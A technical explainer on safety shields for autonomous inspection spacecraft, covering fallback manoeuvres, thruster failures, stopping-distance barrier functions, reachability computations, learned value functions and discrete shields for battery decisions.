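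A quarter-second push at full thrust can make the sideways stop safe. If the push leaves the inspector moving outward at 2 cm/s before it loses thrust, the inspector follows a closed path that never comes closer than about 41 m to the target. It crosses the target's orbital plane about 19 m above or below the target's altitude, so it would still miss if its path slowly shifted forward or backward. Engineers call this kind of path a safety ellipse. An ellipse that lies entirely in the orbital plane doesn't give the same protection, because it crosses the along-track axis twice per orbit, and a shift along the track can move one of those crossings onto the target.

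An along-track speed error of 1 cm/s moves the ellipse about 184 m along the track every orbit. Differences in air drag between the two spacecraft also move it gradually. The set of parking ellipses is invariant under the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, but a real inspector has to correct its path from time to time or choose an ellipse that can drift without crossing the target.

### Leaving the target

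The fallback can also take the inspector away from the target. In a coasting abort, the inspector turns its thrusters off and continues on its current path. This is the only manoeuvre that needs no thrust, but it works only if that path misses the target. An inspector 100 m ahead of the target and closing at 1 m/s would coast into it in about a minute and a half.

A powered collision-avoidance manoeuvre uses thrust to reach a safer path. In Starek and colleagues' version, the spacecraft first coasts until its altitude is outside the range covered by the keep-out zone. It then fires its thrusters once to enter a circular orbit slightly higher or lower than the target's, and drifts steadily away. The difference in altitude also prevents a collision if one spacecraft eventually laps the other. The planner times the burn to use the least fuel, which improves the chance of resuming the mission.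 It rejects the manoeuvre if the exhaust would hit the target.

The table compares the options for the running example, in which the inspector is 100 m above the target and moving forward at 1 m/s. It treats each burn as instantaneous.

| Fallback | Velocity change | Where the inspector goes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and hold | 1.00 m/s, then 1.94 m/s per orbit | Stays 100 m above the target |
| Parking ellipse | 1.21 m/s | Circles the target at 100 to 200 m |
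| Circular orbit | 1.15 m/s | Stays 100 m higher and falls 0.9 km further behind per orbit |
| Coasting abort | None | Climbs to 4.6 km above the target and is 22 km behind it after one orbit |
| Sun-pointing safe mode | None, apart from turning | Same path as the coasting abort |

From this state, coasting keeps the inspector at least 100 m from the target, but takes it out of the work area after about 14 minutes. The parking ellipse keeps the inspector near the target, so it is the better choice if operators expect to resume the inspection soon, while the circular orbit is better if the target is behaving strangely.

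ADRAS-J, which Astroscale flew in 2024 to inspect a discarded Japanese rocket stage, made two powered aborts. SpaceNews reported in July that the first came about a third of the way through a flight around the stage at a distance of 50 m. Astroscale said an attitude anomaly had triggered the onboard collision avoidance system. The system triggered the second abort on a later approach, while ADRAS-J was holding its position about 15 m from the planned capture point. Astroscale attributed this one to an anomaly in the spacecraft's orientation relative to the stage. Both times, ADRAS-J moved away safely, as designed.

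Holding position was not enough in either case, because the spacecraft could no longer rely on its orientation relative to an object a few tens of metres away. The aborts are good evidence that an onboard system can initiate and carry out a departure in orbit. But they depended on working thrusters, so they don't show what would have happened if propulsion had failed at 15 m.

### Plans A to D

A mission may need several fallbacks, because some problems last for a second and others for days. Dunlap and colleagues arranged them into four plans in 2021:

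- **Plan A** is the primary controller.
- **Plan B** is the shield's ordinary intervention. It is *unlatched*, which means that the primary controller gets control back as soon as its commands are acceptable again.
- **Plan C** hands control to the fallback and is *latched*, so the fallback stays in charge until a specified condition is met. The parking ellipse is their example.
- **Plan D** is also latched, and its purpose is to prevent the complete loss of the spacecraft. Their example is Sun-pointing safe mode.

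Plan B suits a primary controller that occasionally commands too much speed. The shield corrects the command and the inspection continues. Plan C is for when Plan B is not enough, when a fault undermines the shield's guarantee, or when an operator wants to pause and investigate. Without the latch, a faulty controller would regain control each time the fallback brought the inspector back to a comfortable distance, and could cause the same problem again.

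Designers have to decide what releases the latch. If the cause was a brief loss of navigation, the software could return control after the estimate has been good for several minutes. If the cause is unknown, an operator should decide. The fallback has to remain safe during the wait, which is another reason to prefer an ellipse to a hover that uses fuel.

Safe mode doesn't change the inspector's path, so an inspector whose thrusters still work should join a safe parking ellipse first and then turn towards the Sun. It can do both because staying on the ellipse requires no thrust.

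This order is almost the reverse of the one for ground robots. A wheeled robot can stop and then choose its next action, but before an inspector spacecraft turns its thrusters off, it has to choose the path it will follow while it waits.

A latched Plan C sends the inspector to a parking ellipse before its fuel runs out. In the running example, reaching an ellipse takes about 1.2 m/s, so the inspector must switch by the time it has used 18.8 m/s of its 20 m/s allowance. If it had the same velocity but were 400 m above the target, it would need about 1.8 m/s, because a larger ellipse requires a higher backward speed. A fixed fuel reserve would therefore be too large in some states and too small in others.

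The shield has to predict the motion until the inspector has settled on the ellipse, or it will underestimate the fuel needed. The switch also leaves no fuel for later corrections. A designer who expects the inspector to wait for several days should set the fuel limit below what the tank holds and keep the difference for correcting drift.

### When the thrusters fail

Braking, joining an ellipse and flying away all require thrust, so none of them is possible if every thruster fails. Passive safety covers that case. Starek and colleagues contrast it with *active safety*, in which the spacecraft can still reach safety using whichever thrusters remain. Passive safety is simpler to check because the only case is zero thrust, but it forbids many useful paths from which a spacecraft with one failed thruster could easily escape.

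The difficulty with active safety is the number of possible failures. For a spacecraft with $K$ thrusters, of which up to $F$ may fail, the number of cases is

$$N_{\text{fail}} = \sum_{f=0}^{F} \binom{K}{f}.$$

Twelve thrusters with up to three failures give 299 cases, and the fallback has to work in each of them at every point where a failure could occur. Starek and colleagues fix one escape manoeuvre in advance for each state, rather than searching for the best one in every case, and then check whether the remaining thrusters could carry it out. This may reject a state from which a different manoeuvre would have worked, but it never accepts one from which the chosen manoeuvre would fail. Most of the checking can be done on the ground and the results stored.

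The analysis covers thrusters that are stuck off. It assumes that zero thrust is always possible, which is false if a valve sticks open. A spacecraft with that fault can't coast, so it needs a second valve that can cut off the propellant, or enough opposing thrust to cancel the push.

Starek and colleagues say that designers usually allow for at most three failures. Five thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it approached the International Space Station in June 2024 with two astronauts on board, according to The Space Review's account of NASA's investigation report. The capsule lost six-degree-of-freedom control, the ability to move in any direction and turn about any axis. Starliner still docked, but its planned eight-day mission lasted for months while NASA and Boeing tested the thrusters in orbit and on the ground, as Aerospace America reported. NASA later classified the flight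 as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators found hardware failures, cultural problems and gaps in qualification, the process of proving that hardware can do its job, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026).

Thrusters of the same design can fail for the same reason during the same approach. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, five failures at once would be almost impossible, but that calculation doesn't apply when the thrusters share a fault. An assessor should therefore check what happens if a whole group of thrusters fails, as well as any two or three. In a simulation by Albee and colleagues, four failures among twelve thrusters were enough to make an inspection spacecraft hit a space station.

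Passive safety protects against a shared fault because the spacecraft is already on a safe path before anything breaks. In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for road vehicles. *Reactive* methods start a fallback after the vehicle detects a problem, while *proactive* methods keep several responses available before anyone knows whether the problem will occur. They find that designers mostly handle faults inside a vehicle reactively. A car with a failed sensor can usually still brake, but a spacecraft that has lost its thrusters can't react, so its designers have to prepare for that fault in advance.

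de Maddalena, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Resilient Motion Planning for Free-Flying Space Robots under Actuator Failures*, plan for such failures in advance. Their robot has eight thrusters and must reach a goal on the other side of an obstacle. The planner assigns a probability to losing half the thrusters or all of them, and looks for the route most likely to reach the goal anyway. The best route moves out from behind the obstacle early, then heads straight for the goal, so that from then on the robot would drift there even without thrust. With a 1 per cent chance of a failure on each leg, this route succeeds with a probability of 0.951, compared with 0.878 for a route the planner found earlier in its search. The remaining 4.9 per cent comes from failures that happen while the obstacle is still in the way.

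They also tried the route on a real robot floating on a flat floor. Once the robot had cleared the obstacle, they simulated the loss of all its thrusters by having a controller hold it at the velocity it would have drifted at, and the robot reached the goal. This was a single run, and their model leaves out orbital motion, so a drifting robot moves in a straight line. Their measure of success also differs from that of a shield. Drifting into the goal is ideal if the goal is an empty region, but if it is a docking port, the result is an uncontrolled impact. An inspection spacecraft should aim its drift to miss the target for as long as possible, and accept a path that leads to contact only in the final approach.

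Thrusters can also be unavailable without having failed. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (Borquez, Peng and Bansal, 2026) simulates a spacecraft whose thrusters can operate for 60 seconds and must then stay off for 300 seconds to cool. The primary controller does nothing, and the shield has to fire the thrusters early enough to avoid several obstacles. The shield prevents a collision from both starting positions shown, and each check takes about 0.2 milliseconds.

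The same rule would change the running example considerably. Suppose the inspector is 100 m from the target and approaching at 1 m/s. Braking takes 12 seconds, so it normally has plenty of room to stop. If only five seconds remain before the thrusters have to cool, it can slow only to about 0.6 m/s. It then coasts into the target about two and a half minutes later, halfway through the cooling period. An inspector with the same position and velocity but cool thrusters would stop easily. The shield therefore has to include the thruster timer in the state it checks. Even a small correction by the primary controller can make the brake unavailable a minute later.

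## Deriving a safe set from the stopping distance

If the fallback is to brake, the safe set has a formula short enough to check by hand. The formula depends on the spacecraft's clearance, its closing speed, and the deceleration its thrusters are known to guarantee.

### From stopping distance to permitted speed

A spacecraft that closes at speed $v$ and slows at a constant rate $a$ takes $v/a$ seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is $v/2$, so it travels

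$$D = \frac{v}{2}\cdot\frac{v}{a} = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

If the clearance is $s$, the spacecraft can stop in time as long as $v^2/2a \le s$. The largest permitted closing speed is therefore

$$v_{\text{brake}} = \sqrt{2as}.$$

Doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance, so it takes four times the clearance to permit twice the speed.

The cargo ship Progress 234 crossed this line in June 1997 and hit the space station Mir. Mir's commander was steering the ship by remote control with its radar off, so he had to judge its speed from the size of Mir on a television screen. According to *Collision in Space*, an account of the human factors in the accident, he began continuous braking about 250 m out, a minute before the impact, and the ship struck at about 3 m/s. If the braking was steady and in a straight line, these figures imply that the ship was closing at about 5.3 m/s when the braking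 began and slowed by about 0.04 m/s every second. At that rate, it could have stopped within 250 m only if it had been closing at 4.4 m/s or less. *Valery Ryumin's Comments at the STS-86 FRR Flight Readiness Review* (1997) reports that RSC Energia, the lead organisation for Mir, blamed the commander for braking late and for failing to cancel the ship's sideways velocity.

### How much braking the orbit leaves

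Orbital motion may use up some of the acceleration that the inspector's thrusters can provide, $u/m$ = 0.083 m/s². In their 2023 inspection paper, Dunlap and colleagues subtract the worst case:

$$a = \frac{u}{m} - 3n^2r - 2nv.$$

Here $r$ is the distance to the target and $v$ is the highest speed the constraints allow along any axis (1 m/s). At 60 m, the sum is 0.08333 − 0.00019 − 0.00205 = 0.08109 m/s².

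This is a cautious estimate for an approaching inspector, because the outward push, $3n^2r$, helps it brake on its way in from above or below. The push works against braking when the inspector is flying outward and must stop before the edge of the work area. Dunlap and colleagues use the same $a$ for that limit, which requires an inspector moving outward at 1 m/s to start braking about 6.4 m before the edge.

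### The separation function

Only the part of the velocity that points along the line to the target uses up clearance. Dunlap and colleagues calculate it from the position $\boldsymbol{p}$ and velocity $\boldsymbol{v}$ as

$$v_r = \frac{\boldsymbol{v}\cdot\boldsymbol{p}}{\lVert\boldsymbol{p}\rVert},$$

which is negative when the inspector is closing. Their separation function is

$$h_1 = \sqrt{2a\,s} + v_r \ge 0, \qquad s = \lVert\boldsymbol{p}\rVert - (r_d + r_c).$$

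The square root is the fastest closing speed from which the inspector can still stop. Adding the negative $v_r$ subtracts the actual closing speed, so $h_1$ is how much faster the inspector could be closing and still stop. If $h_1$ is positive, full braking stops the inspector before the boundary. If it is zero, the inspector stops exactly on the boundary, and if it is negative, the inspector crosses the boundary even under full braking. An inspector moving away has a positive $v_r$ and always satisfies the condition.

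An inspector 11 m from the target and heading straight in at 1 m/s satisfied the plain separation rule, $s \ge 0$. With $s$ = 1 m, the square root is 0.40 m/s, so $h_1$ is −0.60 m/s. The shield would therefore have kept the inspector from reaching that state.

Control engineers call a function like $h_1$ a *control barrier function*. It is positive inside the safe set, and the shield limits how quickly a command may reduce it.

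The idea came to spacecraft from robotics. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, derived the same square-root formula for teams of wheeled robots with different acceleration limits and tested it on four physical robots. When two robots approach each other, both can brake, so the formula uses the sum of their decelerations. Dunlap and colleagues do the same for a pair of inspectors, replacing $2a$ with $4a$. This permits a closing speed about 41 per cent higher, but neither inspector can rely on it unless the other brakes too.

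### The same condition in metres

Meinert and colleagues use a different formula for the same idea. If $h$ is the clearance and $\dot h$ its rate of change, they require

$$H = h + \frac{|\dot h|\,\dot h}{2u_{\max}} \ge 0,$$

where $u_{\max}$ is the control authority, which here plays the role of $a$. While the spacecraft is closing, $\dot h$ is negative and the fraction equals minus the stopping distance. $H$ is therefore the clearance that would remain after a full stop. *Multi-Agent Obstacle Avoidance using Velocity Obstacles and Control Barrier Functions* (2024) has nearly the same expression, with a fixed safety margin subtracted and the fraction set to zero when the robots are moving apart.

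Meinert and colleagues took their formula from Breeden and Panagou (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions under High Relative Degree and Input Constraints*, who proved that it works (with the signs reversed, so that safe states are negative). While the spacecraft is closing, the rate of change of $H$ is

$$\dot H = |\dot h|\left(\frac{\ddot h}{u_{\max}} - 1\right).$$

If the thrusters can always make $\ddot h$ at least as large as $u_{\max}$, full braking stops $H$ from falling. If the spacecraft then reaches the boundary, where $h = 0$, with $H \ge 0$, then $\dot h \ge 0$ too, so the spacecraft is not moving inward and does not cross.

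The proof requires that the spacecraft can decelerate at $u_{\max}$ in every permitted state. Breeden and Panagou find the largest valid value on the ground, by searching for the state where braking is weakest. For the inspector, Dunlap and colleagues' formula gives its lowest value, 0.078 m/s², at the edge of the work area. Using that value everywhere would lower the permitted speed at 60 m by only about 0.05 m/s.

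The shield also has to check $h$ itself. An inspector 9 m from the target and moving outward at 1 m/s has already broken the 10 m rule, but its $H$ is about +5 m because outward speed increases $H$. In the same state, the square-root version requires the root of a negative number. It can also cause trouble on the boundary, because the shield needs the slope of the square root to judge commands, and that slope becomes infinite as the clearance reaches zero. The slope of the version in metres stays finite.

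It is also easy to get the units wrong. Meinert and colleagues measure $h$ for their collision avoidance sphere as a difference of squared distances, $r^2 - R^2$, so the control authority must be in m²/s². With a 10 m sphere, the inspector can guarantee about 2 × 10 × 0.081 = 1.6 m²/s², which permits a closing speed of 0.89 m/s at 60 m. Entering the ordinary deceleration, 0.081 m/s², would reduce this limit to 0.20 m/s and make the inspector needlessly slow. If the software worked in kilometres, the same mistake would permit 6.3 m/s, more than twice the speed from which the inspector can stop. Even the correct limit of 0.89 m/s is less than a third of the limit when $h$ is a plain distance, because the control authority has to hold right at the edge of the sphere, where squared distance responds least to thrust.

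### Working the example at 60 m

At 60 m from the target, with a combined radius of 10 m, the inspector has 50 m of clearance. The brake alone would permit

$$\sqrt{2 \times 0.0811 \times 50} \approx 2.8 \text{ m/s}.$$

This speed is above the 1 m/s assumed in the orbital term, but using it instead lowers the answer by less than 0.1 m/s.

The distance-dependent speed limit, $\nu_0 + \nu_1 r$, is much stricter. With $\nu_0$ = 0.2 m/s and $\nu_1 = 2n$, it permits 0.32 m/s. Stopping from there takes four seconds and

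$$\frac{0.32^2}{2 \times 0.0811} \approx 0.64 \text{ m}.$$

The speed limit is therefore the binding constraint at 60 m, as it is over most of the approach:

| Distance to target | Brake alone permits | Speed limit permits |
|---|---|---|
| 390 m | 7.80 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 100 m | 3.82 m/s | 0.41 m/s |
| 60 m | 2.85 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| 20 m | 1.27 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| 11 m | 0.40 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| 10.1 m | 0.13 m/s | 0.22 m/s |

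For an inspector flying along one axis, the separate limit of 1 m/s per axis is the tighter constraint beyond 390 m. Close to the target, the braking constraint is tighter than the speed limit only in the last 30 cm before the 10 m boundary. The shield still needs the braking constraint, because the speed limit alone would let the inspector cross the boundary at 0.22 m/s.

The slower limit mainly gives the inspector more time before it must brake. An inspector closing at 2.8 m/s from 60 m has to brake at full thrust immediately. At 0.32 m/s, it could coast for about two and a half minutes, ignoring orbital drift, and still stop in time. That leaves a margin for a late command or a weak thruster, which a later section adds to this example. If the inspector still hit the target, it would hit with about 1/78 of the energy. Dunlap and colleagues also want the inspector to move slowly enough to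 inspect the target properly. But the last 50 m take about three minutes, compared with just under one minute at 1 m/s.

Human pilots have used a similar rule. *Collision in Space* describes a US reference approach in which the closing speed is 0.1 per cent of the range per second, or 1 m/s at 1 km. At 60 m this gives 0.06 m/s, about a fifth of the inspector's limit. The account describes the rule as very conservative, and the planned approach to Mir was faster.

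### Can the thrusters hold the speed limit?

The inspector's speed limit, like the car's near the wall, must not fall faster than the craft can brake. When the inspector flies straight in at speed $v$, the limit drops by $\nu_1 v$ every second. At 60 m and 0.32 m/s, it falls at 0.0007 m/s², less than 1 per cent of the deceleration the thrusters can provide.

The shield needs this to work everywhere, so Dunlap and colleagues test an artificial worst case. If it passes, the speed limit is control invariant, and it can go straight into the safe set without a separate braking formula:

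$$\nu_1\sqrt{3}\,v_{\max} + 3n^2\,\frac{\sqrt{3}\,v_{\max} - \nu_0}{\nu_1} + 2nv_{\max} \le \frac{u}{m}.$$

The factor $\sqrt{3}\,v_{\max}$, about 1.73 m/s, is the inspector's total speed when it moves at 1 m/s along all three axes. The first term is how quickly the limit falls at that speed. The fraction in the second is the distance at which the limit reaches 1.73 m/s, about 746 m, so this term is the orbital push there. The third is the acceleration caused by the rotating frame. For the running example,

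$$0.00356 + 0.00236 + 0.00205 \approx 0.008 \text{ m/s}^2,$$

against 0.083 m/s² available. The thrusters pass with about ten times the acceleration they need.

The real requirement is lower still because the acceleration from the rotating frame always acts at right angles to the velocity, so it turns the inspector without changing its speed. The outward push also slows an approaching inspector, so it cannot do the most harm while the limit is falling fastest. An assessor should use the 2023 version of the test, because the version in Dunlap and colleagues' 2021 docking paper compares a force with an acceleration.

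With these thrusters, the slope $\nu_1$ could be about 23 times steeper before the test failed. Some published limits are steeper still. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) describes a docking controller with a computer-checked proof that it obeys the same kind of limit, with the same $\nu_0$ but a slope of 0.5 per second, almost 250 times the inspector's. The paper's main docking model puts no bound on thrust, but the inspector's thrust is bounded, and it could not keep to that limit at any distance from the target. Even right beside the target, where the limit is lowest at 0.2 m/s, an inspector moving at the limit would have to slow by 0.1 m/s every second, and its thrusters can slow it by only 0.083 m/s in that time.

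### What the formula gives up

The stopping formula treats the approach as motion along a line. Sideways motion tends to carry the inspector past the target, so this simplification is still safe. At 60 m, a sideways speed of 1 m/s adds the equivalent of about 0.017 m/s² of braking, a fifth of what the thrusters provide. Wang and colleagues include this effect when they work out which commands to allow, but leave it out of the barrier function.

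The simplification makes the shield reject some harmless paths. Suppose the other speed rules didn't apply, and an inspector at 60 m was moving at 3.5 m/s, 30 degrees off the direction to the target. It would pass about 30 m from the target's centre, well outside the boundary. But its closing speed is 3.0 m/s, so $h_1$ is negative and the shield would treat it as a collision course. Braking also isn't always the best escape. Simulations after the Mir accident found that several other manoeuvres, or not firing the cargo ship's thrusters at all, would have avoided the collision.

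A more serious problem is that the formula assumes full thrust directly away from the target, or towards it when the inspector is nearing the edge of the work area. The inspector in the running example has thrusters on every axis, so it can produce at least 1 N in any direction. But the separation function doesn't account for thrust needed for another constraint. If avoiding the Sun cone takes half the braking force, the inspector needs about twice the distance to stop, but $h_1$ still assumes full braking. Competing demands like these caused the failures among Dunlap and colleagues' five inspectors.

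The formula also requires a single deceleration value that holds throughout the stop. This assumption is reasonable within 1 km of a target in low Earth orbit, where the orbital terms hardly change. Breeden and Panagou note that a spacecraft operating over a wide range of altitudes may have no such value, or only one so low that it rules out many safe states. When gravity varies in a known way with altitude, they replace the constant with a function of position and compare kinetic energy with potential energy instead of speed with distance. Finding such a function can be difficult for other systems.

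## Computing safe sets when there is no stopping formula

The stopping formula works because the inspector can push in any direction and brakes along a nearly straight line. An inspector with one engine has to turn before it can brake, and a fallback that ends on a parking ellipse follows a curve. Neither case has a short formula for its safe set, so the shield must either simulate the fallback in flight or look up an answer that engineers computed beforehand.

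### Simulating the fallback

The most direct test is to simulate the fallback from the state in question. If the simulated path breaks no constraint and ends in the backup set, the state is safe. Let $\boldsymbol{x}_b(\tau)$ be the state that the fallback reaches after $\tau$ seconds, $T$ the length of the simulation, and $h_b$ a function that is zero or positive inside the backup set. The state passes if

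$$\varphi_i(\boldsymbol{x}_b(\tau)) \ge 0 \text{ for every } i \text{ and all } \tau \in [0, T], \quad \text{and} \quad h_b(\boldsymbol{x}_b(T)) \ge 0.$$

The states that pass form an invariant set under the fallback. When a spacecraft has followed the fallback for ten seconds, the simulation has already checked the rest of its path into the backup set. Control engineers call this an implicit safe set because nobody has to write down its shape.

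The stopping formula rejected an inspector 60 m from the target that was moving at 3.5 m/s, 30 degrees off the direction to the target. A simulation accepts it, if the other speed rules again don't apply. The inspector brakes fully against its direction of travel, passes about 30 m from the target's centre and stops about 38 m from it. If the motion is in the target's orbital plane, the parking ellipse through the stopping point stays at least 19 m away, so the inspector can join it safely.

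The set still contains only the states from which this particular fallback works. The simulation also checks the path only at certain moments, so it can miss a violation. If the inspector coasts at 1 m/s and the simulation checks its position every 10 seconds, the path can cut 1.3 m into the 10 m keep-out sphere between checks. With a check every second, it can cut in about a centimetre. Designers can allow for this by adding a margin to each constraint, based on how far the spacecraft can move between checks.

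Small disturbances push a real spacecraft off the simulated path. Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, therefore simulate a box of possible states instead of a single path. Their spacecraft must keep one of its axes within a fixed angle of a given direction, while unknown torques of limited size act on it. At each update, the shield takes three steps:

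1. It computes a box containing every state the spacecraft could reach in a short time under the primary controller's command.
2. Starting from that box, it computes a series of boxes containing every state the spacecraft could then reach under the fallback.
3. It passes the command if every fallback box satisfies the pointing limit and the last one lies entirely inside the backup set.

One simulation produces the whole series of boxes. It has twice the usual number of variables because it tracks the lowest and highest value of each. The boxes are larger than they need to be, so the shield rejects some safe states, but it accepts no unsafe ones as long as the torques stay within the assumed limits.

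Abate and colleagues tested the method on a rotating platform at Georgia Tech that a person commanded with a joystick. The controller updated about ten times a second, and each check took about a millisecond. They had computed the backup set in advance, using an optimisation method that also proves the set invariant under the worst permitted torque. With a larger backup set, each check needs less computation because the fallback reaches the set sooner.

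### Combining several backup sets

A shield can also simulate more than one fallback. The 2023 parking-ellipse fallback fails for an inspector at rest directly to the side of the target, but a fallback that first gives the inspector a small outward push works from there. A shield that simulates both can permit that state.

The union of the two sets is safe because every state in it has at least one fallback that works. But a shield built around only one set keeps the spacecraft inside that set, even where the two overlap and the spacecraft could cross into the other. *SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) combines the sets so that the spacecraft can move between them without the shield switching control laws.

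Each fallback's score is its smallest margin to any constraint along its simulated path or its margin inside the backup set at the end, whichever is smaller. A state belongs to the combined set if the best score is at least zero. The shield then looks for a command that doesn't reduce the scores too quickly. It relaxes this condition for fallbacks that score below the best, since they may not work from the present state anyway, but never for the best one.

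When several fallbacks work from the same state, the method needs one command that satisfies the conditions for all of them. Ong and colleagues assume that such a command exists and that checking the path at sampled moments is enough. A designer who uses the method has to justify both assumptions for their spacecraft.

In the first simulation, a satellite with weak torque must keep its heat shield within 80 degrees of a fixed direction. One backup set is centred on that direction, and four others are centred 40 degrees away on different sides. The satellite could follow a path along the edge of the permitted region with all five backup sets, but could not get close to the edge with only one.

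In the second simulation, a satellite orbits the asteroid Bennu. Its maximum acceleration is 0.00025 m/s² along each axis, less than a three-hundredth of the inspector's. The satellite must avoid an elliptical debris field and stay within 1,225 m of the asteroid's centre, while trying to follow an ellipse that ranges from about 450 to 1,150 m. The four backup sets surround circular orbits of different sizes, and each fallback has 5,000 seconds to reach its set.

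All the methods in the comparison kept the satellite safe, but some let it follow the ellipse more closely than others. A single backup set with no simulated fallback restricted it most. Simulating several fallbacks let it follow the ellipse for a large part of the mission. Ong and colleagues show the improvement in plots but don't measure how much larger the safe set became. Each added fallback requires another simulation per check, so four fallbacks need four simulations.

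### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Even a long list of fallbacks may omit the one that would have worked. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability covers every possible use of the thrusters, so in principle it computes the largest safe set.

The method computes a *value function*. Its value at each state is the smallest margin the spacecraft would ever have from then on if it used its thrusters as well as possible under worst-case disturbances. If the value is zero or positive, the spacecraft can stay within the constraints forever. If it is negative, no sequence of commands can guarantee that.

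At 40 m from the wall, the car moving at 20 m/s can stop with 15 m to spare, so its value is 15 m. At 20 m from the wall, its value is −5 m. The function $H$ in the previous section likewise gives the clearance left after a full stop. For motion along a line with constant braking, an engineer can work out the value function by hand.

For most other systems, a computer has to calculate a value for each point on a grid of states. Each point's value starts as its present margin. The computer then finds the highest value the spacecraft could reach from that point one time step later, allowing for the worst disturbance. If this is lower than the point's current value, it replaces it. The computer repeats this step across the grid until the values stop changing. The calculation also produces the fallback, which at each point is the command that leads to the highest value.

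The grid grows very quickly with the number of components in the state:

| System | Components | Cells with 50 points per axis |
|---|---|---|
| Car approaching a wall | 2 | 2,500 |
| Inspector moving only in the orbital plane | 4 | 6.25 million |
| Inspector moving in three dimensions | 6 | 15.6 billion |
| Inspector that must also control its orientation | 13 | about 10²² |

At four bytes per cell, the six-dimensional table would take more than 60 GB and still be too coarse. The inspector's work area is 2,000 m wide, so the grid points would be about 41 m apart, and the whole keep-out sphere could fit between them.

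The inspector's cross-track motion doesn't affect its motion in the orbital plane, and each axis has its own thrust, so a designer could shrink the problem by computing one value function for the plane, with 6.25 million cells, and another for cross-track motion, with 2,500. For the separation rule, a state is safe if the inspector can keep 10 m away using either part of its motion alone. This test rejects some safe states from which the inspector would need to use both parts, but the grid points could be much closer together.

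Borquez and colleagues computed a value function for the spacecraft whose thrusters have to cool after use. The state has five continuous components: two for position, two for velocity and one for the timer. The spacecraft also has three modes (idle, thrusting and cooling), each with its own value function. In flight, the shield just looks up the precomputed value, so each check took only 0.19 milliseconds on a laptop processor.

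Most of the computing happens before the flight. Computing time grows with the square of the number of modes and exponentially with the number of continuous components. For a four-legged robot, a grid with 980,000 points took about seven hours on a laptop. At the same rate per point, the inspector's six-dimensional grid would take almost 13 years. A faster computer would help, but each extra component would still multiply the computing time by 50.

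The guarantee is exact only if the grid is infinitely fine. On a real grid, the shield has to estimate values between grid points, and the errors tend to be largest near sharp corners, such as those of a docking port. Borquez and colleagues add that no algorithm can compute the exact set for every system that switches between modes. An assessor should ask how large the grid error could be and whether the shield keeps a margin to cover it.

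The assessor should also check which sign the software treats as safe. In Borquez and colleagues' shield, a positive value means that the spacecraft can avoid a collision, but in the same paper's docking calculation, a negative value means that it can dock without colliding. Software that mixed up the two conventions would permit only the states it should block.

### Learning the value function

A neural network can approximate the value function without storing a grid. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (Thorup, Castelletto and colleagues, 2026) uses one for a spacecraft docking with a target that is not tumbling. The state has 13 components: three each for position, velocity and rotation rate, and four for orientation. The network has three hidden layers of 512 nodes, or about half a million weights, in place of a grid with some 10²² cells.

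Their value function estimates whether the spacecraft can reach the docking port within a time limit without hitting the target. This is hard to learn because the port is on the target, which the spacecraft has to avoid.

They trained the network by penalising values that did not satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation and, at the same time, comparing its values with the results of a planner that simulated many trajectories. They added a further penalty when the network classified a state as safe but the planner had found no safe route from it. They started with very short time limits and extended them to 10 seconds, lengthening the limit only when the network's values matched the planner's results closely enough. Training took about 28 hours on a workstation with two graphics cards.

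In 10,000 simulated flights from random starting states, the spacecraft docked in 98.88 per cent, collided in 0.58 per cent and ran out of time in the rest. Computing each command took 16 milliseconds on the workstation. Thorup and colleagues also compared five controllers on the same 500 starting states:

| Controller | Docked | Collided | Ran out of time | Time per command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
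| Learned value function | 99.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 16 ms |
| Planner guided by the learned value function | 83.0% | 1.4% | 15.6% | 12.7 s |
| Planner alone | 0% | 27.0% | 73.0% | 19.6 s |
| Network trained without the planner's examples | 0% | 0.6% | 99.4% | 5.9 ms |
| Reinforcement learning | 0% | 0.6% | 99.4% | 0.4 ms |

The learned value function is clearly the best controller of the five, but it can't serve as proof that a state is safe. The collisions alone don't show this, since some random starting states may have been impossible to save. Thorup and colleagues tested the network more directly on a simpler version of the problem, with six components, where they could compare it with a grid. The network accepted 81 per cent of the states the grid accepted and 0.15 per cent of those the grid rejected.

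Some of those disagreements may be errors in the grid. But even a very small share of wrongly accepted states matters to a shield, because the primary controller may steer towards the same states repeatedly. A low average error over random states is therefore weak evidence that the shield is safe. The 13-component model also has no disturbances, and Thorup and colleagues leave formal verification of the network to future work.

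A designer can still use a learned controller as a fallback if the shield checks it by simulation. The shield would run the frozen network forward from a given state and accept that state only if the path was safe and ended in a verified backup set. The guarantee would rest on the simulation and the backup set, so an error in the network's estimate would not make the check wrong, though a poor network would make the shield reject more states.

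### Shields for batteries and reaction wheels

So far, the shield has checked thrust commands at least several times a second. A person or a program must also decide every few minutes whether the satellite should take pictures, send data to the ground, charge its battery or slow its reaction wheels. The satellite spins these wheels to turn itself, and outside torques gradually speed them up until they can't absorb any more.

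For decisions like these, engineers can divide the state into a limited number of categories and list where each action could lead. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard way to compute a shield from such a list:

1. Mark every state that breaks a constraint as dangerous.
2. Look at each remaining state. If every available action could lead to a dangerous state, mark this state as dangerous too.
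3. Repeat step 2 until a complete pass adds nothing.
4. In each state that remains, permit only the actions that cannot lead to a dangerous state.

The states that remain are the safe set. The procedure always finishes, because each pass either marks a new state or ends the search.

A battery with four levels shows how it works. The satellite can either take images or charge:

| Battery | If it takes images | If it charges | What the shield permits |
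|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Either action |
| Medium | Low | Medium or High | Charging only |
| Low | Empty | Medium or Empty | Nothing is safe |
| Empty | (already failed) | (already failed) | Nothing is safe |

Charging from Low may fail because the satellite first has to turn its panels towards the Sun, and the turn could use up the remaining energy.

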